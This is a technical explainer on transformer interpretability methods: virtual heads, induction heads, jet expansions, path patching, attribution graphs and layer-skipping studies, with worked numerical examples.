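Reading the tables by their largest entries can be misleading. A head may have a small entry for a useful skip-trigram because another head already covers it. Attention scores can also be compared only within one destination, since adding 5 to every score for the same destination leaves its attention weights unchanged.

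Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a more serious problem when they expanded a one-layer transformer they had trained, with four heads, an MLP and no normalization, into tables of this kind. The largest direct-path entry for the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the entry can only make predictions worse.

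Such an entry can remain after training because training does not set each entry independently. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so its direct-path table has 16.8 million entries, but W_U and W_E together contain only about 2.1 million numbers. Adjusting those numbers to improve one entry changes many others. The entry for "utions" does little harm because other paths usually lower the same logit.

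Turner and colleagues also followed the model as it completed the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where "E" has to follow "IN". The direct, attention and MLP paths each gave their highest score to a different wrong token. "E" was the only continuation that scored fairly high on all three paths, and it had the highest total. The terms add up to the logits, as Elhage and colleagues say, but even a correct reading of one term may not reveal what the model predicts.

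### Multiplying out two layers

Adding a second attention layer inserts another factor into the product. Write a for a head in the first layer and b for a head in the second:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_b A^b ⊗ W_OV^b) · (Id + Σ_a A^a ⊗ W_OV^a) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

With 12 heads, each layer offers 13 options, so multiplying out gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms of these types:

| Type | Term | Number |
|---|---|---|
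| Direct path | Id ⊗ W_U W_E | 1 |
| Single-head term | A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E) | 24 |
| Virtual attention head | (A^b A^a) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^b W_OV^a W_E) | 144 |

The single-head terms have the same form in both layers, so the term for a second-layer head contains only what the head moves from the original token embeddings. What it moves from the output of a first-layer head belongs to a virtual attention head.

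A virtual head has an attention pattern and an OV matrix, like an ordinary head, but each is the product of its component heads' corresponding matrices. Suppose heads a and b both attend entirely to the previous token. Head a copies information from position i − 2 to position i − 1, and head b copies it from there to position i. The entry of A^b A^a for destination i and source i − 2 is therefore 1, so the virtual head attends two tokens back.

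Real heads are usually less exact. If both heads give 80% of their attention to the previous token and 20% to the current one, the virtual head gives 64% to the token two back, 32% to the previous token and 4% to the current one, which still adds up to 100%.

This pattern has no effect when the product W_OV^b W_OV^a is zero, because the whole term is then zero. Each head reads from and writes to at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and the product is zero if head b reads nothing from the directions that head a writes to.

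Elhage and colleagues speculated about what virtual heads might do in larger models. They often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and they suggested that virtual heads may attend two tokens back instead. In principle, virtual heads could also implement more abstract patterns. For example, a head that finds the previous clause and a head that finds the subject of a clause could together find the subject of the previous clause. Virtual heads might also suit small tasks, such as passing on whether a text is in the past tense, for which a full 64-dimensional head is wasteful.

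### Expanding the attention scores

The expansion into 169 logit terms holds the attention patterns fixed. In a one-layer model, we can explain the patterns with the QK circuit, which scores pairs of tokens. But a second-layer head computes its scores from the residual stream after the first layer has added its outputs. At each position, that stream is the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of the 12 first-layer heads, 13 vectors in all.

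The score multiplies the stream at the destination by the stream at the source, with W_QK in between:

scoreᵢⱼ = (eᵢ + Σ_a aᵢ)ᵀ W_QK (eⱼ + Σ_a aⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the token embedding at position i, and aᵢ is head a's output there. The query side comes from the destination position and the key side from the source position. Multiplying out the parentheses gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms for each second-layer head, or 2,028 for all twelve. Of the 169 terms, one uses only token embeddings, 12 involve a first-layer head only on the query side, 12 only on the key side, and 144 on both sides.

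Elhage and colleagues write each term as A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. A_q describes how information moved between positions before it reached the query side, A_k does the same for the key side, and W is the table that gives the score for each pair of tokens. Given the first layer's attention patterns, the terms add up exactly to the attention score. The softmax then turns this score into an attention weight that also depends on the scores for all other sources, so the terms do not add up to the weight.

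A first-layer head can thus influence a second-layer head in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition, after the query, key and value matrices that read the earlier head's output. Nanda illustrates them with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in", using earlier components of any kind:

- In Q-composition, an earlier component records at "in" that the previous word was "located", so the later head looks for a place.
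- In K-composition, an earlier component marks "Tower" as the end of a name, so later heads can find it.
- In V-composition, an earlier component has written at "Tower" that the thing is in Paris, and the later head moves this fact to "in".

Only V-composition creates virtual heads, because the two heads move information in sequence and a single head can represent the combined movement. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and the softmax prevents them from reducing to a product of two heads. Nanda adds that composition is a matter of degree, since every head reads a stream that contains the outputs of all earlier heads. The term "composition" usually means that the later head makes substantial use of a particular earlier head's output.

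### An induction head from one key-side term

The most important finding in the two-layer model was a set of second-layer heads that Elhage and colleagues named induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes them as completing sequences of the form A B … A with B. If a text has mentioned "James Bond" and the current token is again "James", an induction head attends to "Bond" and raises its logit.

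One term in the score expansion is enough to produce this. Take a first-layer head that attends to the previous token, and let the second-layer head read its output on the key side. The term is

Id ⊗ A^prev ⊗ W, with W = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev W_E

On the query side, Id leaves the current token in place. On the key side, A^prev moves each token forward by one position. The score for destination i and source j is therefore the entry of W for the tokens tᵢ and tⱼ₋₁. If W has large entries wherever the two tokens are the same, the head attends to positions just after an earlier copy of the current token.

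For the text "James Bond laughed because James", with the second "James" as the current token, the comparison looks like this:

| Source position | Token there | Token moved there by the earlier head | Same as the current token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | James | none | no |
| 2 | Bond | James | yes |
| 3 | laughed | Bond | no |
| 4 | because | laughed | no |
| 5 | James | because | no |

The head attends to position 2, and its OV circuit copies that position's token, which raises the logit of "Bond". The key at position 2 uses "James", which the earlier head brought there, while the value uses "Bond", which was there from the start.

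A one-layer model can't do this. When its heads compute their attention scores, the stream at position 2 contains only "Bond" and no information about the "James" before it. A one-layer copying head can attend from "James" to "Bond" only if it learned during training that these tokens go together.

In the logit expansion, the prediction appears as an ordinary single-head term with source "Bond", destination "James" and output "Bond". This term does not include the previous-token head, although the induction head needs it to find "Bond". The 169 logit terms therefore show that the induction head attended to the right place, but not how it found that place.

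Elhage and colleagues tested the account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which tokens usually follow which are useless on such sequences, but the induction heads still attended to the right tokens. They also checked the weights. If the account is right, the OV circuit copies tokens and W matches identical tokens, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored very high on this measure for both.

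They considered whether this check was circular, since they had chosen these heads for their strong K-composition and then examined the K-composition term. They answer that a strong connection could still have had negative eigenvalues. That is a good answer for the signs of the eigenvalues, and the random sequences provide separate evidence about the behavior.

Nanda explains that Q-composition can produce the same behavior in models that store positions in the residual stream. A first-layer head can attend from the second "James" to the first and copy its position, and a second-layer head then uses that position plus one in its query. Elhage and colleagues' models could not use this mechanism because they add position information only when computing queries and keys, so it never enters the residual stream.

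Induction heads can also use more than one term. If a first-layer head attends two tokens back, the second-layer head can compare the token before the current one with the token two places before the source. Together with the basic term, this comparison favors sources that come right after an earlier copy of the last two tokens.

Nanda reports finding induction heads in every multi-layer model examined, up to at least 13 billion parameters. But the simple account probably doesn't cover everything these heads do. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this account on another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer, and refined it but didn't arrive at a fully specific hypothesis.

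### The corrected composition figure

To find out which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head writes. For K-composition the measure is

‖W_QK^b W_OV^a‖ / (‖W_QK^b‖ ‖W_OV^a‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Q-composition uses the transpose of W_QK^b, and V-composition uses W_OV^b. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. The published figure showed only one kind of composition, K-composition between a single previous-token head and several induction heads.

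They later found a bug in the software behind this figure. To save time, the software moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other, which preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm. For example, the column vector (1, 0) times the row vector (0, 1) is a 2 × 2 matrix whose only nonzero entry is 1, so its norm is 1. In the opposite order, the product is the number 0, so its norm is 0.

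The faulty measure was high when a head's query read the same kind of information that the earlier head had moved. Induction heads do this, so the figure highlighted them and hid other connections. The corrected figure still shows the K-composition with the previous-token head, but also more composition overall. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

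The error affected only that figure, but it weakens the first reason Elhage and colleagues gave for ignoring virtual heads, that they saw no significant V-composition. Norms are indirect evidence anyway, because a strong connection between two heads may have little effect on predictions, and 144 weak connections may have a large effect together.

### Measuring the virtual heads run by run

A more direct test is to remove all the virtual heads at once and see how much worse the model predicts. They aren't separate parts that one could switch off, because the output of a second-layer head mixes its single-head term with 12 virtual heads. Computing every term separately would be very slow, and the cost would grow exponentially with the number of layers. Elhage and colleagues avoid this by running the model several times and feeding outputs from one run into the next:

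1. Run the model normally and record all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns frozen. Save the output of every head, but add zero to the stream in its place. Record the loss.
3. Run it with the same frozen patterns, and add to the stream the outputs saved in run 2. Save the new output that each head computes. Record the loss.
4. Repeat, always adding the outputs saved in the previous run, until all the terms are included.

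A two-layer model with one head per layer and a single number as its residual stream shows why this works. Suppose that, with attention frozen, head a outputs twice its input and head b outputs three times its input. Each layer adds its head's output to the stream, so an input of 1 becomes 1 + 2 = 3 after the first layer and 3 + 9 = 12 after the second. The path terms are 1 for the direct path, 2 for head a alone, 3 for head b alone, and 6 for the virtual head, and they also sum to 12.

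| Run | Added to the stream by a and b | Final stream | New outputs of a and b | Terms included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 2 and 3 | direct path |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 2 and 9 | direct path and single heads |
| 4 | 2 and 9 | 12 | 2 and 9 | all |

In run 2, head b receives only the original input because head a has added nothing to the stream. Head b's saved output of 3 is therefore its single-head term. In run 3, head b receives 1 + 2 = 3 and computes 9, which includes the virtual head's 6. The 9 is not added to the stream until run 4.

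In the model with 12 heads per layer, run 2 includes 1 term, run 3 includes 25 and run 4 includes 169. The fall in loss from run 2 to run 3 measures the effect of the single-head terms, and the fall from run 3 to run 4 measures the effect of the virtual heads. Elhage and colleagues found that the virtual heads had only a small marginal effect in this model.

The test measures the marginal effect of the virtual heads, which is what they add when all the single-head terms are already present. They might look more useful if they were added first. The published steps freeze only the attention patterns, so the normalization divisors in runs 2 and 3 can differ from those in the normal run, and some of the change in loss may come from this difference in scale. Even so, the result is much better evidence than the composition figure, because the test measures the effect on the model's predictions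 and covers all 144 virtual heads together.

Elhage and colleagues also divided the single-head terms by layer, and concluded that the second-layer terms deserve the most study. The first layer still matters, because all the later runs reuse the attention patterns from run 1, where the previous-token head had already determined where the induction heads attend. The induction heads therefore still attend to the right tokens in run 2, even though no head adds anything to the stream. In run 3, their predictions count as single-head terms of the second layer.

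The small effect of virtual heads is not evidence about Q- and K-composition, because the procedure removes paths along which one head moves what another has moved but keeps every effect that one head has on another's attention. A test of K-composition would have to remove the previous-token head's output from the keys of the second layer and let the attention patterns change. Elhage and colleagues note that variants of their procedure could isolate Q- or K-composition. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses targeted ablations to test which of the three kinds of composition a two-layer model relies on for a different task, identifying which of two people named in a sentence receives something.

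## How can a single path be isolated or tested in a full-size transformer?

When its attention patterns are held fixed, an attention-only model expands into a sum of terms that can be read individually. A full-size transformer does not, because its MLPs and normalization are nonlinear. It also has far too many paths to inspect one by one. Researchers therefore approximate the nonlinear blocks, change what travels along a chosen path in the real model, or replace the MLPs with parts that are easier to follow. The numbers that these approaches assign to paths measure different things.

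### Jet expansions

A jet, or truncated Taylor expansion, has a center, where one measures a block's value and slopes, and one then evaluates it at some other point. Chen and colleagues apply this to a block f that reads the residual stream. The stream is a sum of pieces, one from each path so far, and they use every piece as a center. Each center yields an estimate of what f outputs for the whole stream, and a weighted average combines the estimates. For two pieces:

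f(x₁ + x₂) ≈ w₁ Jf(x₁) + w₂ Jf(x₂)

Jf(x₁) is the estimate from the expansion around x₁. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The first term represents the path that produced x₁ and then entered f, and the second term represents the corresponding path for x₂.

In the two-block network with f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x², an input of 1 gives the second block 1 over the skip connection and 1 from the first block. As before, a first-order expansion around 1 estimates the second block's output as 3. Both pieces equal 1, so expanding around either one gives the same estimate. With weights w and 1 − w, path 01 contributes 3w and path 11 contributes 3(1 − w). The four paths add up to 5 and the remainder is 1 for any w, so the quality of the fit cannot determine how much of the 3 belongs to each path.

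To expand a whole network, Chen and colleagues repeat this step at every block, using all the terms from the previous step as centers. With L blocks, this gives 2ᴸ equally weighted terms. One more expansion handles the final normalization, and the unembedding matrix turns each term into logits. The remainder is computed by subtraction, so the terms and the remainder always add up to the network's output.

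The remainder need not vanish at higher orders. An ordinary Taylor approximation works well because we can choose a center close to the point of interest. A jet expansion instead uses one piece of the stream as its center and the whole stream as its target, so the distance between them is the same at every order. Only linear networks have zero remainder from the first order on, whatever the weights.

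The language model Llama-2-7B has 64 blocks, so its full expansion would have about 18 quintillion terms. In practice, researchers choose a few centers. The simplest choice is a zero-order expansion with one center, the residual stream partway through the model. This reproduces the logit lens, a common tool that applies the final normalization and the unembedding to that stream to see which token scores highest at that depth. A zero-order expansion leaves everything the later blocks add in the remainder, while a first-order expansion includes a linear estimate of their effect. Chen and colleagues also define a joint lens, which uses the output of every block as a center and gives one term per block.

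Chen and colleagues compared the logits from these lenses with the true logits of several GPT models on 100 sentences. The average cosine similarity was high and often close to 1, though it varied with the model and the order. In one example from GPT-Neo 2.7B, the joint lens gave the same top token as the model at every position. This support is weaker than it appears, because part of the agreement comes from fitting. One can tune the weights separately for each input to make the remainder as small as possible, as they did in this example. Cosine similarity can also be high when two sets of logits favor different tokens. For example, it is 0.995 for the logits (10, 11) and (11, 10).

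The method can also be used without any text. If one leaves out every path through an attention block, the rest of the model depends only on the current token, so one can feed in each token of the vocabulary and read off a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues built such bigram tables for Llama-2-7B and for OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, using the direct path and the paths through a single MLP. In OLMo-7B, the path through the third MLP promotes "-ing" after the current token, and the path through the first promotes both "-ly" and "else". In Llama-2-7B, two different MLPs promote "-ing". An ablation confirmed this for one of the two, as removing it lowered the logit of "-ing" by 9.69 and that of "-ity" by 11.93.

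The evidence for attention heads is much weaker. When the path includes one head from OLMo-7B's first attention block, the tables show three-token patterns such as "for", "use", "purposes". Removing the head lowered the relevant logit by 0.157 for a head that the tables link to mathematics and LaTeX, but by only 0.0001 for one that they link to "into account". Chen and colleagues count every such drop as support, and suggest that some are small because other components do the same job or because they selected too few paths. Either may be true, but a drop of 0.0001 is almost no evidence of what a head does.

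The tables need no test data, so Chen and colleagues used them to compare versions of a model. During OLMo-7B's training, the strongest pairs changed from nonsense such as "ICUirling" to ordinary phrases such as "at least", and they settled after about 200,000 of 555,000 steps. Between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the probability on a list of toxic pairs hardly changed, from 0.03445 to 0.03377, although the score on a standard toxicity test fell from 21.25 to 0. Chen and colleagues conclude that the chat training hid toxic knowledge rather than removing it. Their tests with provocative prompts support this, since the chat version still produced toxic text for 84% of the hardest prompts, compared with 88% for the original. The table alone would be poor evidence because it omits attention, so it would not show changes in how the model uses context.

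### Path patching

Path patching leaves the model's functions as they are and changes only what they receive. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to find out how GPT-2 small completes an unfinished sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model favors "Mary", with a logit on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name. To test whether one attention head affects some later component, they proceeded as follows:

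1. Run the model on the original sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save the outputs again.
3. Run it on the original sentence once more, but give the later component the head's output from the altered sentence. All other heads keep their original outputs.
4. Recompute everything after the later component, and measure how much the difference between the two names' logits changes.

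Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backward. They first found three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) that directly raise the logit of the right name. They then patched only the queries of those three heads to find which other heads influence where they attend, and found four that steer them away from the repeated name. They continued this way until they had a circuit (a part of the model that suffices for a task) of 26 of the model's 144 heads. When they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

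Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. They copy every part of the calculation that feeds more than one later part, until each path has its own copy of the input. For two blocks this gives

y₂ = x₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂ + f₁(x₃))

This is the unraveled view with separate labels for the inputs. If all four inputs are the same, the network produces its ordinary output. To test path 11, we replace x₃ with a different input, called the counterfactual, and keep the other three unchanged.

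The result is what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls a path-specific effect. For example, a drug might lower the risk of a stroke both by reducing blood pressure and by thinning the blood. Its effect through blood pressure is how much the risk would change if blood pressure responded as though the patient had taken the drug, while everything else responded as though the patient had not. Researchers can't arrange this in a real patient, but they can compute it in a neural network. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their calculation equals Pearl's effect for a system without randomness.

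Path-specific effects do not generally add up. In the example network, let the original input be 1 and the counterfactual 0, so that replacing all four copies changes the output from 6 to 0. Replacing them one at a time gives these drops:

| Path | Output after the swap | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 01 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 3 | 3 |

The drops total 8. Starting from zeros everywhere and restoring each path alone raises the output by 1 per path, for a total of 4. Neither total equals the actual change of 6, because the effect of a path through f₂ depends on what else f₂ receives. Path 11 has an effect of 3 when the other paths are intact and 1 when they are zeroed. The method correctly reveals this dependence, which is a property of the network, but the effects therefore cannot be treated as shares of the output.

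When a test covers several paths at once, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give all of them the same counterfactual. If three blocks compute the same thing and a later step averages their outputs, three different counterfactuals would produce a mixture that no single input could cause. Using one counterfactual also saves a lot of computation. The number of copied inputs grows exponentially with depth, but each copy can take only two values, so the software can compute a repeated expression such as f₁ of the counterfactual once and reuse it.

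### Edges and paths

Much of the work called path patching tests something between an edge and a path. An edge connects two components directly, and many paths can share it. In GPT-2 small, with each attention block counted as one unit, patching the edge from the attention block of layer 10 to the MLP of the same layer changes about 4.2 million paths.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) give an intermediate case in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. They studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", after which GPT-2 small prefers numbers above 32. Their counterfactual was the same sentence with the start year changed to 1701. To see what attention block 10 contributes through MLP 10, they patched two continuations together, one from MLP 10 straight to the logits and the other through MLP 11. They left the two continuations through attention block 11 unchanged,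 so the test covered half the paths that use the edge from attention block 10 to MLP 10. Similarly, Wang and colleagues call a connection between two heads direct even if it passes through MLPs, so the direct effect of a layer 9 head on the logits combines eight routes.

Bundling paths like this is reasonable, since nobody could test 4.2 million separately, and Hanna and colleagues used it to reach a fairly complete account. They measured the total probability of later years minus that of earlier ones, which was 81.7% in the normal model. It was still 72.7% when only the paths in their circuit received the original sentence. When those paths received the altered sentence and everything else received the original, it fell to −36.6%. But an effect that a paper reports for a "path" may be the combined effect of many paths, and two papers may group paths differently.

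### What path patching can miss

Wang and colleagues found that their three name-moving heads had large effects on the logits, but removing all three lowered the logit difference by only 5% because several later heads compensated. The path-patching runs had missed this compensation because they kept those later heads at their original outputs. The measured effect of a path therefore shows how much the model relies on it in normal operation, which may be far more than the model would lose without it. The circuit as a whole can also respond to the removal of heads differently from the full model. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would expose such differences and found discrepancies of up to 87% of the original logit difference.

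Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that a set of paths can pass the test without including every path that matters. If ten identical voters decide by majority, any six can reproduce the result, so the test cannot show that the other four also vote. Paths that cancel cause the opposite problem. If a block computes roughly −x, swapping either the path through it or the path around it has a large effect, but swapping both together changes almost nothing.

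The counterfactual also determines what the test can detect. When a prompt consists of "The organization estimates that" followed by a number and a hyphen, GPT-2 small continues with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of one attention head lowered this to 82.5%, but replacing that input with the one from a sentence containing a different number left it at 88.0%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that the head detects only that the token is a number. Because both sentences contain a number, path patching between them tests only whether the head carries information about which number it is, and correctly shows that it doesn't.

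Their study of induction heads shows how demanding the method can be. They tested the standard account on a two-layer attention-only model by swapping the inputs on all paths to the induction heads except those that matter under that account. On their scale, 100% means the loss stays the same on every token, and 0% means the account does no better than ignoring the induction heads.

| Paths to the induction heads that keep the original input | Behavior explained |
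|---|---|
| Token embeddings for queries and values, previous-token head for keys | 28.2% |
| Also paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position | 48.6% |
| Also information from up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let one head repeat earlier tokens regardless of what preceded them | 73.5% |

The textbook account thus explains little more than a quarter of what these heads do on ordinary web text. Some of the rest is a behavior other than induction, in which one of the two heads raises the probability of any distinctive word, such as a name, that has already appeared. Elhage and colleagues had tested their induction heads on repeated random tokens, where this behavior would have been hard to notice.

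### The cost of path patching

Each test runs the model at least once over many sentences, and a search repeats the test for every possible sender and receiver. The early studies used GPT-2 small, which is tiny by today's standards. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by first discarding heads that are unlikely to matter. It scores each head by how much its activations differ between the original and altered sentences, weighted by the size of the model's weights. Some necessary heads behave the same on both, so it also keeps the heads that an ordinary pruning method selects. This removes 56% of the heads on average, and path patching then searches the rest.

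Across five tasks and four models, the largest being Qwen2.5-7B, the shortcut needed between 2.5 and 15 times fewer operations than full path patching. The resulting circuits retained about 70% of the models' performance, compared with 76% for the full search. They included only about 64% of the heads that the full search found, but the full search is probably not a reliable standard, because Andersen and colleagues also found circuits with different heads that performed just as well or better. They applied both methods only to attention heads, so the results don't cover paths through MLPs, which did most of the computation in the greater-than task.

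### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which consists of millions of learned units called features. Each feature is active on only a few tokens and ideally responds to one recognizable concept. It reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training makes the features reproduce the original MLPs' outputs while keeping few features active at a time.

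The substitute is far from perfect. In an 18-layer model, with 10 million features in place of the MLPs, the most likely next token was the same as the original model's for 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts that the model answered wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so this was a fairly hard test. For a detailed analysis they therefore take one prompt at a time and correct the substitute:

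1. They run the original model and save its attention patterns and normalization divisors, which stay fixed from then on.
2. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the features' version of it. Each difference becomes an error node.
3. They connect the token embeddings, active features, error nodes and logits in an attribution graph. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight of the connection between them.

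The corrected substitute matches the original model exactly on that prompt, as a jet expansion does with its remainder included. With everything else held fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its input, before the threshold that determines whether the feature is active. Each edge is a sum over all routes between its two ends through attention heads and skip connections. In a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, a single edge from a token embedding to a logit could combine all 13¹² paths through attention.

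Features also influence each other through chains of other features. Suppose the edge from a to b has strength 0.5, the edge from b to c has strength 0.4, and the edge from a to c has strength 0.3. The chain through b has strength 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the total influence of a on c is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

A matrix does this for the whole graph. Let A hold the strengths of all edges. The entries of A² are the total strengths of all chains of two edges, those of A³ of three edges, and so on. Influence only flows forward through the model, so the graph has no loops and the powers eventually become zero. The sum over all lengths is

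A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels everything except I, so the sum equals (I − A)⁻¹. A single matrix inversion therefore replaces a search through every chain.

Before this step, Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge with its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. The resulting influence scores measure how strongly two nodes are connected, but not whether the effect is positive or negative. If the edge from a to c in the example were −0.3, the signed total would be 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, but the influence would still be 0.5. The scores help identify which nodes to examine, but they are not shares of the logit.

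This ranking matters because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This leaves roughly 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The pruned graph has three main routes, which run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote the first letter of each word.

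### How faithful attribution graphs are

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a chain traced back to one ends there unexplained. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, features and token embeddings supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the logits could be traced back to the tokens without meeting an error node. Errors can dominate on unusual text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost every node at the scrambled words was an error node, and the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

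Matching the model on one prompt also doesn't prove that the features work the way the MLPs do. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by removing features one at a time from the original model and comparing the effects on later features with the influence scores. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts. In another test, they made the same small change to the original model and to the substitute. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so short chains are more trustworthy than long ones.

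Changing one feature and measuring the next is a weak test of a path. With attention fixed, the second feature will almost certainly change by the value on the edge between them, because the measured change and the edge's value both come from the same weights. A more informative test is whether the change carries through to later features as predicted.

The cross-layer design makes chains shorter. In the graphs for one example prompt, their average length was 2.3, compared with 3.7 for the layer-by-layer version, in which a separate set of features replaces each MLP. These lengths count edges between features, so they can't be compared with path lengths in blocks. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the layer-by-layer version has a seven-edge chain of Copenhagen features only, which the cross-layer version reduces to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read,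 but it may hide real steps, because it doesn't show the features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce each other from layer to layer in the layer-by-layer version.

Training the features takes most of the compute, and building a graph afterward takes little. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for a larger set of features on a model with 9 billion. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that builds these graphs for popular open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, have since published replications and extensions of the method.

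### Splitting a small change into four pathways

A researcher who wants to know only which types of block carry an effect can do without features and use the split described earlier, from *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*. Its bypass, attention-only, MLP-only and mixed parts add up exactly to the first-order change in the output. The paper also measures how far the four parts reinforce or cancel each other, with the ratio

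R = (sum of the parts)² / (sum of the squared parts)

If the parts had equal sizes and random signs, R would average 1. R is 4 for four equal parts with the same sign, and 0 for two parts of equal size and opposite sign. In the two-block example, with f₁ as the attention block and f₂ as the MLP, the four terms of the gradient are 1, 1, 4 and 4, so R is 100/34, or about 2.9.

The paper applied this to real models by changing the background texture in photographs of birds, measuring how this shifted the stream halfway through an image classifier, and following the shift to the output. In ViT-B/16, a transformer for images, R was 0.284, mostly because the mixed part opposed the others. Random shifts gave 0.277, so this cancellation has little to do with backgrounds and seems to be a general property of the model's later blocks. It is not a general property of transformers, since Swin-T, another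 image transformer, had an R of 1.113 for the same kind of change. Measurements with actual changes to ViT-B/16 showed the same opposition between the mixed part and the rest as the first-order calculation, so the linear approximation was adequate for changes of that size.

In ViT-B/16 and two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, the attention-only part tended to oppose the mixed part, and the bypass tended to oppose the MLP-only part. Examining only one of these parts would therefore overestimate its effect on the output.

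The ratio also depends on how one groups the paths. When the paper divided the same total effect in ViT-B/16 by depth instead of by type of block, R rose from 0.284 to 0.409. In the two language models, separating a selected group of MLP units from the rest revealed cancellation that the four-way split had hidden, because opposing units had been in the same group. So an R near 1 doesn't prove that the individual paths act independently, since large opposing effects may have canceled within each group.

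### What each method holds fixed

| Method | Held fixed | What the numbers add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Jet expansion | The chosen centers and weights | The output, if one includes the remainder |
| Path patching | The original input on every path outside the test | No fixed total |
| Attribution graph | Attention patterns, normalization divisors and error nodes | A feature's input or a logit for edges, but no output for influence scores |
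| Four-pathway split | The slopes of all later blocks | The first-order change in the output |

The two-block network outputs 6. Its first-order jet terms add up to 5, the drops from path patching add up to 8, and the terms of the four-pathway split add up to 10. None of these totals is a mistake, but whether a path "accounts for half the output" depends on the method.

The choice also affects which parts of a computation a method can show. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The attribution graph for its answer leads mainly from the letter "B" in the question to the letter "B" in the answer. It omits the step of recognizing 1945 as correct, because that step determined where the model attended and the graph takes attention patterns as given. A bigram table from a jet expansion would also miss this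 step, because it leaves out attention altogether. The four-pathway split includes changes in attention, but it would assign them to the attention-only or mixed part without identifying a head. Path patching could test the step directly by changing the date only where a particular head computes its attention scores, but the experimenter would first need to suspect that head.

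## Do the layers of language models vote separately or compute together?

Path patching is too slow to test every path through a large language model, so researchers usually test the ensemble view on whole layers. A layer here is an attention block together with the MLP block that follows it. Two layers compute together if what the later one writes to the residual stream depends on what the earlier one wrote, and act separately if it doesn't. Studies from 2025 and 2026 support both answers, partly because they measured different things.

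### Skipping layers in Llama and Qwen

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer open model from Meta, while it processed ten school math problems. For every later layer they measured

‖change in the layer's output‖ / ‖its normal output‖

and took the largest value over all tokens and problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the outputs of later layers a great deal. Skipping one in the second half changed them little, yet these late layers mattered about as much for the model's predictions as the early ones. This is how separate votes would look, since each late layer affects the result without affecting the other voters much. Using the largest value strengthens the finding, because it means that late layers had little effect even on the most sensitive token.

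In a second test, they skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a chosen position and looked for effects on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Late layers therefore seem to work mainly on the prediction for the current token rather than on intermediate results that later tokens could use. The logit lens supports this, since its predictions start to approach the model's final prediction at around the same depth.

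Part of the effect may come from the relative size of layer outputs. The stream grows with depth, and Csordás and colleagues found that layer outputs become much smaller relative to it around the middle of the model. Because every block normalizes its input, removing a small part of the stream barely changes what the next block receives. Late layers would therefore look fairly independent whatever they computed.

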